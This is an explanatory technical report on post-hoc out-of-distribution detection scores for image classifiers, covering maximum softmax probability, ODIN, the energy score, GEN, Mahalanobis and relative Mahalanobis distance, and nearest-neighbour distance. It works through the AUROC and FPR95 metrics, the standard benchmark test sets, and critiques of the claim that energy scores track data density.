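# Post-hoc scores for out-of-distribution detection, from energy to activation shaping: how they work and whether their rankings hold

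## What is a post-hoc out-of-distribution score, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of telling whether an input to a trained machine-learning model is the kind of data the model was trained on. The problem is acute for classifiers because they must choose from a fixed list of answers. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes gives every photograph one of those labels, even if the object in it belongs to none of them. The wrong label often comes with a high probability, and a doctor or driver relying on it can't tell from the output that it is wrong.

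A post-hoc score is a number computed from a trained classifier's outputs or internal values to flag out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers have published dozens of these scores. The best known since 2020 are energy, nearest-neighbour distance, ViM, ReAct, ASH and SCALE. A paper introducing a new score typically includes a table in which it beats older ones. The strength of this evidence depends on the network, test images and measure used.

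### One image, from pixels to probabilities

A photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, belongs to none of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is a common ImageNet classifier. Its layers turn the photograph, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, into a vector h of 2,048 numbers, called the penultimate features or activations. None of these numbers is negative, because the network applies a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, before it averages the last feature maps into h.

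One layer remains. It multiplies the features by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a vector b:

z = Wᵀh + b

The result z holds 1,000 logits, one per class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, and it is large when the features fit the weights for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model predicts the class with the largest probability. Every class is wrong for the flying fox, but the softmax probabilities must still sum to one, so the wrong classes share all of the probability. The exponential also magnifies small leads between logits, so one wrong class can get most of it. With three classes and logits of 5, 1 and 0, the top class gets about 98%.

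### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same kind of data as the training set and show one of its classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs belong to none of those classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for the field, defines the distinction by labels, with no label shared between the ID and OOD sets. For a network trained to classify only animals, a picture of a car is OOD. A blurred picture of a dog is still ID, even if the training set had no blurred pictures, because its correct label is still "dog".

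Photographs often show more than one thing, which makes it harder to decide whether they are OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any ID class, even in the background. A photo of a flying fox alone is OOD for an ImageNet classifier, but a photo of a flying fox in front of oranges is not, because "orange" is an ImageNet class.

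Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, addresses nearly the same problem but also requires the model to assign the right class to any input it judges to be known. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) write that open-set recognition concerns only new classes, while OOD detection covers any change in the data, including changes in low-level image statistics. Most of that difference disappears when OOD inputs are defined as those whose labels are disjoint from the training classes, and the two fields now share test sets.

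### From a score to a detector

A score S assigns one number to each input x. A threshold λ turns the score into a detector that accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. In this report, a higher score means that x is more likely to be ID. A large distance from the training data suggests that x is OOD, so distance-based scores use the negative distance. Some papers use the opposite convention, where a higher score means that x is more likely to be OOD.

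Users usually set λ without OOD examples, by computing the score on held-out ID images and picking the value that 95% of them reach. The other 5% are wrongly flagged as OOD, an error rate the user accepts in advance.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, point out that post-hoc methods run on an existing network without retraining, leave its accuracy on ID images unchanged, and do not require seeing the OOD inputs beforehand. Accuracy can stay the same because detection and classification can be separate steps. Even if a score alters the image or the features, the label for an accepted image can still come from the original network. Methods that change the training do not guarantee this. Most of those that Zhang and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point, and one of them, MOS, lowered it by more than three on ImageNet.

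However, many post-hoc scores have settings to tune, such as a clipping level or a number of neighbours, and tuning them usually requires some OOD images.

### The baseline: maximum softmax probability

The oldest score still in general use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

The use of softmax confidence as an out-of-distribution score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fed it random Gaussian noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, which is absurd as an estimate of how likely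 the network was to be right. But detection depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, and a random digit outscored a random noise image 90% of the time.

The same goes for the threshold. On ImageNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 95% of ID images pass at an MSP cut-off of just 38%, both for a ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer (ViT), which has a quite different design.

MSP fails when it no longer ranks in-distribution inputs above out-of-distribution ones, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the fact that a network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise affine. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. For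 almost any input x, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there as α grows, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of one class tends to 1. The theorem requires the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, so they tested the construction on images. Starting from uniform noise, they looked for the smallest scaling factor α that produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and about 99% or more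 still got over 95% confidence.

The problem also occurs with real photographs. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

The number of classes also affects how well a score works. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained one architecture on between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured the share of OOD images that MSP wrongly accepted at the same 95% setting. That share rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. Good results on ten classes are therefore weak evidence that a score will work well on a thousand.

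Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced an early refinement, ODIN, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to rise more for ID images. In their best-known result, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, but they had tuned the temperature and the size of the pixel change on images held out from the same OOD sets they tested on.

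### What the later scores read

It is natural to sort the scores by whether they use h, z or p, because each step from h to z to p discards information that a score computed later cannot use. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this division. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. The last linear layer discards more, because it maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can vary in many directions without changing any logit.

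- **Probabilities.** MSP and ODIN read the softmax output.
- **Logits.** The maximum logit score takes the largest logit, and the energy score takes the log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits.
- **Features.** Mahalanobis distance compares h with the average features of each training class, taking account of how the features vary together. Nearest-neighbour distance compares h with the features of individual training images.
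- **Edited features.** ReAct, ASH and SCALE clip, prune or rescale h, recompute the logits, and usually apply the energy score to the result. The general name for this is activation shaping.

ViM belongs to more than one group because it combines a measurement on the features with the logits. Other boundaries between groups are also a matter of choice. Krumpl and colleagues group ViM with the activation-shaping methods as "hybrid", and have further groups for scores that use gradients or features from earlier layers.

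### AUROC and FPR95

Most published comparisons use two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a value below 50% means the score tends to rank OOD inputs above ID inputs. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

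The two can rank scores differently. Suppose there are 20 ID images and 5 OOD images, and scores A and B take the following invented values.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ID images (20) | 4, 7, and each whole number from 23 to 40 | each whole number from 21 to 40 |
| OOD images (5) | 5, 10, 12, 15, 18 | 5, 8, 12, 16, 37.5 |
| Pairs in which the ID image scores higher | 91 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
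| **AUROC** | **91%** | **83%** |
| Threshold that accepts 19 of 20 ID images | 7 | 22 |
| OOD images accepted | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **FPR95** | **80%** | **20%** |

To compute the AUROC, we compare every ID image with every OOD image, which makes 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, and count the pairs in which the ID image scores higher. Under score A, the eighteen high ID images score above all five OOD images, which gives 90 pairs. The ID image at 7 scores above only the OOD image at 5, and the ID image at 4 scores above none, so the total is 91. Under score B, all twenty ID images score above the four low OOD images, which gives 80 pairs. Only the ID images at 38, 39 and 40 score above the OOD image at 37.5, so the total is 83.

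To compute FPR95, we set the threshold at the highest value that still keeps 19 of the 20 ID images, then count the OOD images that score above it. The threshold is 7 under score A, with four OOD images above it, and 22 under score B, with only one above it.

Score A has a better AUROC than score B but a much worse FPR95. Two stray ID images with low scores put only 9 pairs in the wrong order, but they lower score A's threshold below the scores of most OOD images. Score B gives a single OOD image a very high score, which puts 17 pairs in the wrong order but adds only one false acceptance. The metrics disagree because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, whereas FPR95 depends on the ID scores only through their lower tail.

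AUROC and FPR95 sometimes rank scores differently in real results, so a claim that one score beats another is incomplete unless it names the measure. In Huang and Li's comparison on images of textures, Mahalanobis distance had the worst AUROC of six methods, 72.10%, but the second-best FPR95, 52.23%. MSP had a better AUROC, 74.45%, but a worse FPR95, 82.73%. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, report a similar split between MSP and energy for a CIFAR-10 network, again on textures. MSP had the better AUROC, 88.50% to 85.22%, and energy had the better FPR95, 52.79% to 59.28%.

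AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as taking the logarithm of MSP, changes neither measure.

The choice of which group counts as "positive" can change FPR95, but not AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC stays the same if one swaps the two groups and flips the sign of the score. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the invented example, catching 95% of five OOD images means catching all five. Score A then flags 2 of the 20 ID images (10%) and score B flags 17 (85%), so A wins under this definition, whereas B wins when ID is the positive class.

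Neither number measures how often an alarm is correct, because neither accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%. It catches 80 of the OOD inputs but also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495, so about one alarm in seven is correct. Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, not the proportion in use.

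### The usual test sets

A test bed consists of an ID dataset, on which the network trains, and several OOD datasets. Researchers divide the OOD datasets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which clearly differ from them. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses the following arrangement.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
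| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments on them take little computing. SVHN contains images of house numbers. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet that keeps the full-sized photographs but needs much less computing than the full dataset.

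The ImageNet test sets were built in very different ways. Vaze and colleagues drew SSB-Hard from ImageNet-21K, the much larger parent collection. They measured how far each class outside ImageNet's 1,000 lies from those 1,000 in a tree of word meanings, and kept the 1,000 closest. The benchmark uses 980 of these, with 49,000 images. NINCO has only 5,879 images in 64 classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves for objects from the ImageNet classes. The iNaturalist set holds 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species, and Textures has 5,640 images of patterns such as stripes. OpenImage-O, assembled by Wang and colleagues, contains 17,632 images that people picked one at a time from a general photo collection, without using a list of search tags.

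"Near" and "far" mean slightly different things in the CIFAR and ImageNet halves of the table. For CIFAR, the division is by content, with other everyday objects counted as near and digits, patterns and scenery as far. That judgement is hard to make with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues instead counted the datasets that existing detectors handled poorly as near. As expected, MSP does worse on near-OOD for ImageNet, with an AUROC of 76.02% against 85.23% on far-OOD. On CIFAR-100 the order is reversed, with 80.27% on near-OOD and 77.76% on far-OOD, so images that look more foreign to a person are not always easier for a score to detect.

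Older ImageNet papers often use a different group of four datasets, which Huang and Li introduced: iNaturalist, Textures, and 10,000 images each from the scene collections SUN and Places. The benchmark's ImageNet test beds leave out SUN and Places, many of whose images turned out to show ImageNet objects. Averages from those papers and from the benchmark therefore cover different images, even when the network and the score are the same.

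## Why use the energy of the logits instead of softmax confidence?

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between the logits, so it stays the same when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount. In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, which does reflect the logits' overall level. The name comes from energy-based models, an older family of machine-learning models that assign each input a number, its energy, which should be low for inputs like the training data and high for others. The score has no settings to tune and takes almost no computation.

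### From the softmax denominator to a score

Physicists use the softmax formula for the probability that a system is in state k, where the energy of that state is −zₖ. In that reading, the logarithm of the denominator, Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), is the negative of the system's free energy. Liu and colleagues use this quantity as the score:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A high logit for any class raises S(x). To compare it with MSP, take the logarithm of the largest softmax probability:

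log MSP = maxₖ zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = largest logit − energy score

If every logit rises by the same amount, both terms on the right rise by that amount, and MSP does not change. Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits (10, 2, 1) for one input and (6, −2, −3) for another. Each logit of the second input is 4 lower, so the gaps between logits are the same and both inputs have a top probability of 99.95%. Their energy scores are 10.0005 and 6.0005, which differ by exactly 4.

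Liu and colleagues compare the scores of two images on a WideResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. MSP already ranks the two images correctly, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so the wider gap in energy improves neither measure. Energy is a better detector only if it corrects pairs that MSP ranks in the wrong order.

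Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) argues that this also affects entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. Entropy can be close to zero whether an input's logits are high or low, as long as the softmax output has a sharp peak. The paper therefore uses energy to adjust conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible classes instead of a single one.

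### How far is energy from the largest logit?

A simpler way to keep the level is to use the largest logit itself as the score, which is known as MaxLogit. For K classes, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, relate the two scores by a bound:

maxₖ zₖ < log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ≤ maxₖ zₖ + log K

The left side holds because the sum contains the exponential of the largest logit plus other positive terms. The right side holds because none of the K terms is greater than that exponential. The difference is at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. If two inputs' energy scores differ by more than log K, MaxLogit must rank them in the same order. The scores of the CIFAR-10 image and the house number differ by 4.08, so MaxLogit ranks them in the same order too.

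The energy score exceeds MaxLogit by exactly −log MSP, which is close to zero for a confident prediction and reaches log K when all K classes are equally likely. The two scores therefore disagree mainly on low-confidence inputs, where energy can produce odd rankings. For example, logits of (6, 0, 0) give a confidence of 99.5% and an energy score of 6.005, while logits of (6, 6, 6) give 33.3% and 7.10. Energy ranks the second input as more likely to be ID, MaxLogit ties the two, and MSP scores the first much higher.

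The energy score can include a temperature T, which makes it T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). This approaches the largest logit as T approaches zero, and the average logit plus a constant as T grows. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and found that FPR95 got worse as T increased, so they recommend T = 1. A large temperature therefore doesn't help energy the way it helps ODIN, whose score is a softmax probability.

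### The original results

The main experiment used the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and six sets of OOD images. LSUN and iSUN contain scene photographs. LSUN appears twice, once cropped and once shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. All values are percentages.

| OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
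| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| **Average** | **51.04** | **33.01** | **90.90** | **91.88** |

The abstract reports the drop of 18.03 points in average FPR95 from using energy instead of MSP. Average AUROC rose by less than one point. AUROC fell on SVHN and Textures, so MSP must be the better score at some other thresholds on those datasets.

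With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, energy lowered average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised average AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. The split on SVHN reversed, with energy now better on AUROC (73.99% against 71.44%) but worse on FPR95 (85.82% against 84.59%).

In Liu and colleagues' paper, Mahalanobis distance had a higher average AUROC than energy on CIFAR-10 (93.27%) and a much lower FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (54.04%). They favor energy partly for convenience, since Mahalanobis distance has settings to tune and sometimes needs extra data to do so.

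The evidence was also narrow, since every network was a WideResNet and none had more than 100 classes. In the published reviews of Liu and colleagues' paper, one reviewer doubted that the conclusions would extend beyond CIFAR, and another asked whether the authors had tried other architectures. The paper's best CIFAR-10 result, an average FPR95 of 3.32%, came from fine-tuning the network on a large set of outlier images, so it doesn't measure the performance of a post-hoc score.

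### Does the energy score track the density of the data?

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer energy. An energy-based model turns a score into a probability density over inputs:

p(x) = exp(S(x)) / Z

Here Z is the integral of exp(S(x)) over all possible inputs, which makes the density integrate to one. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = S(x) − log Z. Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy score gives the same order as ranking them by p(x). The corresponding equation for MSP has an extra term, the largest logit, which varies between inputs. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs" and that softmax confidence is not. Later papers on other problems repeat this conclusion, including *ETran* (2023), on choosing a pre-trained model for a new task, and *Energy-based Domain-Adaptive Segmentation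 with Depth Guidance* (2024).

This proof defines p(x) from the score itself, so the same equation holds for any function of the input for which Z is finite, including the average brightness of an image. The proof therefore doesn't show whether p(x) resembles the density of the training data, which is what a user needs to know. Only training could produce that resemblance.

Standard training doesn't determine the energy score. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image is −log of the probability given to the correct class. Adding the same amount c(x) to every logit, where c can be any function of the input, leaves all the probabilities and therefore the loss unchanged, but it changes the energy score by c(x). The energy score can therefore take any values without affecting the classifier's predictions, and two networks with identical predictions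 and loss could rank the same inputs in opposite orders by energy.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) made this point in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, before the energy score for OOD detection existed. They describe the level of the logits as an "extra degree of freedom" that ordinary classifiers leave unused, and they trained it separately to represent log p(x). *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) writes out the shift and concludes that a model's energy and its class probabilities can be optimised independently. Elflein's master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), calls uncertainty estimates based on the sum of exponentiated logits "meaningless" under cross-entropy training.

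Grathwohl and colleagues' model, JEM, allows a rough test of the idea that energy detects OOD inputs because it tracks density. Its loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that raises the energy score on training images and lowers it on images sampled from the model. If the idea is right, energy should work especially well on JEM. The table gives AUROC in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10. Glow is a generative model that computes density exactly, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

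| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 5 | 55 | 57 |
| JEM, density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, MSP | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 91 | 87 | 78 |

The first three rows come from Grathwohl and colleagues and the last from Liu and colleagues. JEM's density ranks inputs exactly as its energy score does, and it did worse than MSP from the same network on all three datasets. Energy did much better in a classifier not trained to model density. A reviewer of the energy paper asked why the results differed. The networks in the two papers differ in more than the loss, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the result is the opposite of what the density explanation predicts.

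The Glow row also suggests that density itself may be a poor score. An AUROC of 5% means that Glow almost always gave house numbers a higher density than the kind of images it was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues partly explain this by proving that ranking inputs by the true ID density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID images from uniform random noise. We have little reason to expect a classifier that separates animals from noise to also be good at separating animals from house numbers.

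One can model a density directly, as *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) does for the network's features by assuming that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. Its score, GEM, had an FPR95 16.57 points lower than energy's on CIFAR-100. GEM's guarantee of matching the true likelihood depends on the Gaussian assumption.

### What fixes the level in practice

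The strongest reply to the shift argument is that real networks don't end up with an arbitrary c(x). The loss may not depend on the level of the logits, but the architecture and the optimiser still produce a particular level, which could be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their equivalences describe ideal solutions, and that real methods can have implicit biases. Liu and colleagues write that free energy tends to be lower for ID inputs, so these inputs tend to have higher energy scores.

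Training may be why ID inputs tend to have higher energy scores. For one training image, a gradient step on the logits raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. These changes add up to zero, so the average logit stays the same. For example, a step from (2, 0, 0) to (4, −1, −1) leaves the average at 0.67 but raises the energy score from 2.24 to 4.01. Once the correct class has the highest probability, any small step of this kind raises the energy score. But the score rises because the logits spread apart, which also raises MSP, and no part of the loss lowers the score of OOD inputs.

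The same cancellation occurs in the weights of the last layer. Each gradient step changes the classes' weight vectors by amounts that sum to zero, so the average of these vectors keeps its small random starting value. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, brings this average closer to zero. The average logit should then stay near zero for every input, ID or OOD. This holds for gradient descent with or without momentum, but only approximately for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

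So the optimiser can fix the level that the loss leaves open, but this has an awkward consequence for the original argument. For each class, log pₖ = zₖ − S(x). Averaging over the classes when the average logit is zero gives

S(x) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

If a network's logits have the same average for every input, the energy score can be computed from the softmax probabilities alone. The logits (10, 2, 1) and (6, −2, −3) give the same probabilities, but their averages are 4.33 and 0.33, so such a network could not produce both. Energy still differs from MSP in this case because it depends on how small the small probabilities are, but it contains no information beyond the full list of probabilities.

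A zero average doesn't make the energy score behave like a density either. Elflein trained a small ReLU network with cross-entropy on points from three well-separated clusters in a plane. It soon classified them perfectly, but its energy score kept rising with distance from the clusters, so the farthest points looked the most like ID data. An argument by Hein and colleagues suggests why. Far enough out in any direction, each logit of a ReLU network is a linear function of distance. If the logits always average zero, they can't all slope downwards, so unless they are all flat, the largest one rises and the energy score rises with it.

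Elflein proves that changing the architecture can prevent this. If the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU and all the weights after it are negative, growing features push every logit down, and the energy score falls without limit far from the data. Ordinary classifiers don't constrain their weights this way. Behaviour at infinite distance matters less for images than for points in a plane, because pixel values are bounded. Still, the experiment shows that cross-entropy training alone does not guarantee a sensible energy score.

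Guarrera and colleagues found that the largest logit also tends to be higher for some predicted classes than for others in the CIFAR networks that Liu and colleagues had used. A single threshold therefore wrongly flags many more ID images of one class than of another, and the overall false-alarm rate changes with the mix of classes. Guarrera and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each predicted class. *TriScore* (2026) addresses a similar problem by subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

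### GEN and the return to probabilities

If much of what energy uses is already in the full list of probabilities, a score built from that list might do as well. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, a paper by a different group from the one behind energy, propose such a score. GEN stands for generalized entropy. As described in DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a software tutorial, it sums a function of the k largest softmax probabilities. With a minus sign added so that higher means more likely ID, it is

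S(x) = −Σ pᵢ^γ (1 − pᵢ)^γ, summed over the k largest probabilities

Each term is zero when a probability is exactly 0 or 1 and largest when it is 0.5. The recommended exponent, γ = 0.1, is small, which makes GEN very sensitive to classes with low probabilities. A probability of 0.001 contributes about 0.50 to the sum, compared with 0.87 for a probability of 0.5. With many classes, noise from hundreds of tiny probabilities could dominate the score, so GEN uses only the k largest probabilities.

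Like MSP, GEN gives the logits (10, 2, 1) and (6, −2, −3) the same score, so it loses the information that energy was meant to recover. But it needs only the softmax output, not the logits, the training data or any outliers. The experiments in *GEN* were also broader than the original tests of energy, with ImageNet as the ID dataset and six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers.

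## What do distances in feature space detect?

Unlike energy and GEN, distance-based scores use the penultimate features h. The idea is that a network gives images of the same class similar features, so an image whose features are far from those of all the training images is probably unfamiliar. The scores differ in what they measure the distance to and how they weight each direction in feature space.

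### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known distance score for classifiers. To use it, we first run the N training images through the network and average the features of each class c, which gives a class mean μ_c. We then subtract from each training image's features the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix of what remains:

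V = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(hᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

Here yᵢ is the class of training image i. All classes share the matrix V. A separate matrix for each ImageNet class wouldn't work with a ResNet-50, because about 1,300 images per class are too few to estimate an invertible matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers. The score of a new image is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

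The inverse matrix V⁻¹ divides the squared deviation in each principal direction by the variance of the training features in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance where the variance is 1, but 400 where the variance is 0.01. The score is therefore very sensitive to small deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary.

This distance is the natural choice if each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and the shared covariance V. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that such a model gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so a softmax classifier's features "might also follow" it. This argument is weak, because many other distributions are compatible with a softmax output. As experimental evidence, they report that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the original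 classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

However, accuracy can't test the part of the score that matters most for OOD detection. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

hᵀV⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀV⁻¹h + μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is nearest. The other two terms are linear in h plus a constant, like a logit. The first term lets the score reflect that an image is far from every class, but a classifier can be perfectly accurate whether or not that term is a good guide to OOD inputs.

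Lee and colleagues also changed each pixel slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does for softmax confidence, and took a weighted sum of the scores computed at several layers. The table shows their results for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD images.

| Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.53 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 13.45 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.49 | 93.92 |
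| Mahalanobis with pixel changes | 7.74 | 98.30 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.55 | 98.37 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.58 | 99.14 |

The basic score beat MSP but lost clearly to ODIN, so the refinements account for most of the success. They also need more data, since Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights on validation samples. Later work has mostly gone back to using only the last features, as Müller and Hein note in *Mahalanobis++* (2025). "Mahalanobis" results in recent papers therefore often come from a much simpler method than the one that made the name well known.

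### Relative Mahalanobis distance and near-OOD inputs

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that the basic Mahalanobis score often fails on near-OOD images. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, its AUROC was 74.91%, compared with 80.14% for MSP.

To find out why, they split the squared distance into the contribution of each principal direction. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the OOD images lay farther from the nearest class mean than the ID images did. In the remaining directions the two groups looked alike, but each direction still adds a random amount to every image's distance. Together, these random amounts obscure the difference in the first 120.

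Ren and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two ID classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first feature, and the OOD points had means of −3 and +3. The other 1,023 features had the same distribution for all points. An OOD point is typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first feature, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. But the other features together add a random amount to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. A normal approximation gives an AUROC of about 83%, and the simulation gave 83.13%. The score therefore ranked about one in six pairs of ID and OOD points in the wrong order, even though the first feature alone separated the groups almost perfectly.

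Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without using the labels. If d_c(h) is the squared distance to class c, and d₀(h) is the squared distance under this background Gaussian, the score is

S(x) = −min_c [d_c(h) − d₀(h)]

In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. In the simulation, the AUROC rose to 100%. For the CIFAR-100 network it rose to 81.01%, much higher than the basic score but less than one point better than MSP.

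The subtraction can remove useful evidence along with the noise. If an OOD image is unusual in a direction where the training classes don't differ, both distances increase, and most of the increase cancels. Whether subtracting helps depends on the network. For a ViT pre-trained on a large dataset but not fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative version raised AUROC from 67.19% to 79.91%. After fine-tuning, the basic version was slightly better, with 94.42% against 93.09%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of the directions that don't help to tell classes apart.

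Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a similar pattern with ImageNet as the ID dataset, where the relative version helped most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. But they also found a ViT for which most of the detection came from the low-variance directions, so those directions are not always noise.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

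Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian model altogether. Their method, KNN, divides each feature vector by its length, which leaves only its direction:

u = h / ‖h‖

It stores u for every training image. For a new image, it sorts the stored vectors by their distance from the new one and takes minus the distance to the k-th closest:

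S(x) = −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

KNN doesn't assume that classes have a particular shape or the same spread, and it doesn't use class labels. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class for normality, and the test rejected the Gaussian assumption. With thousands of images, though, such a test can reject a Gaussian for small departures that hardly affect detection. KNN does assume that ordinary distance between directions is meaningful. It has no counterpart to V⁻¹, so a difference of a given size counts equally in every direction, however much the training features vary there.

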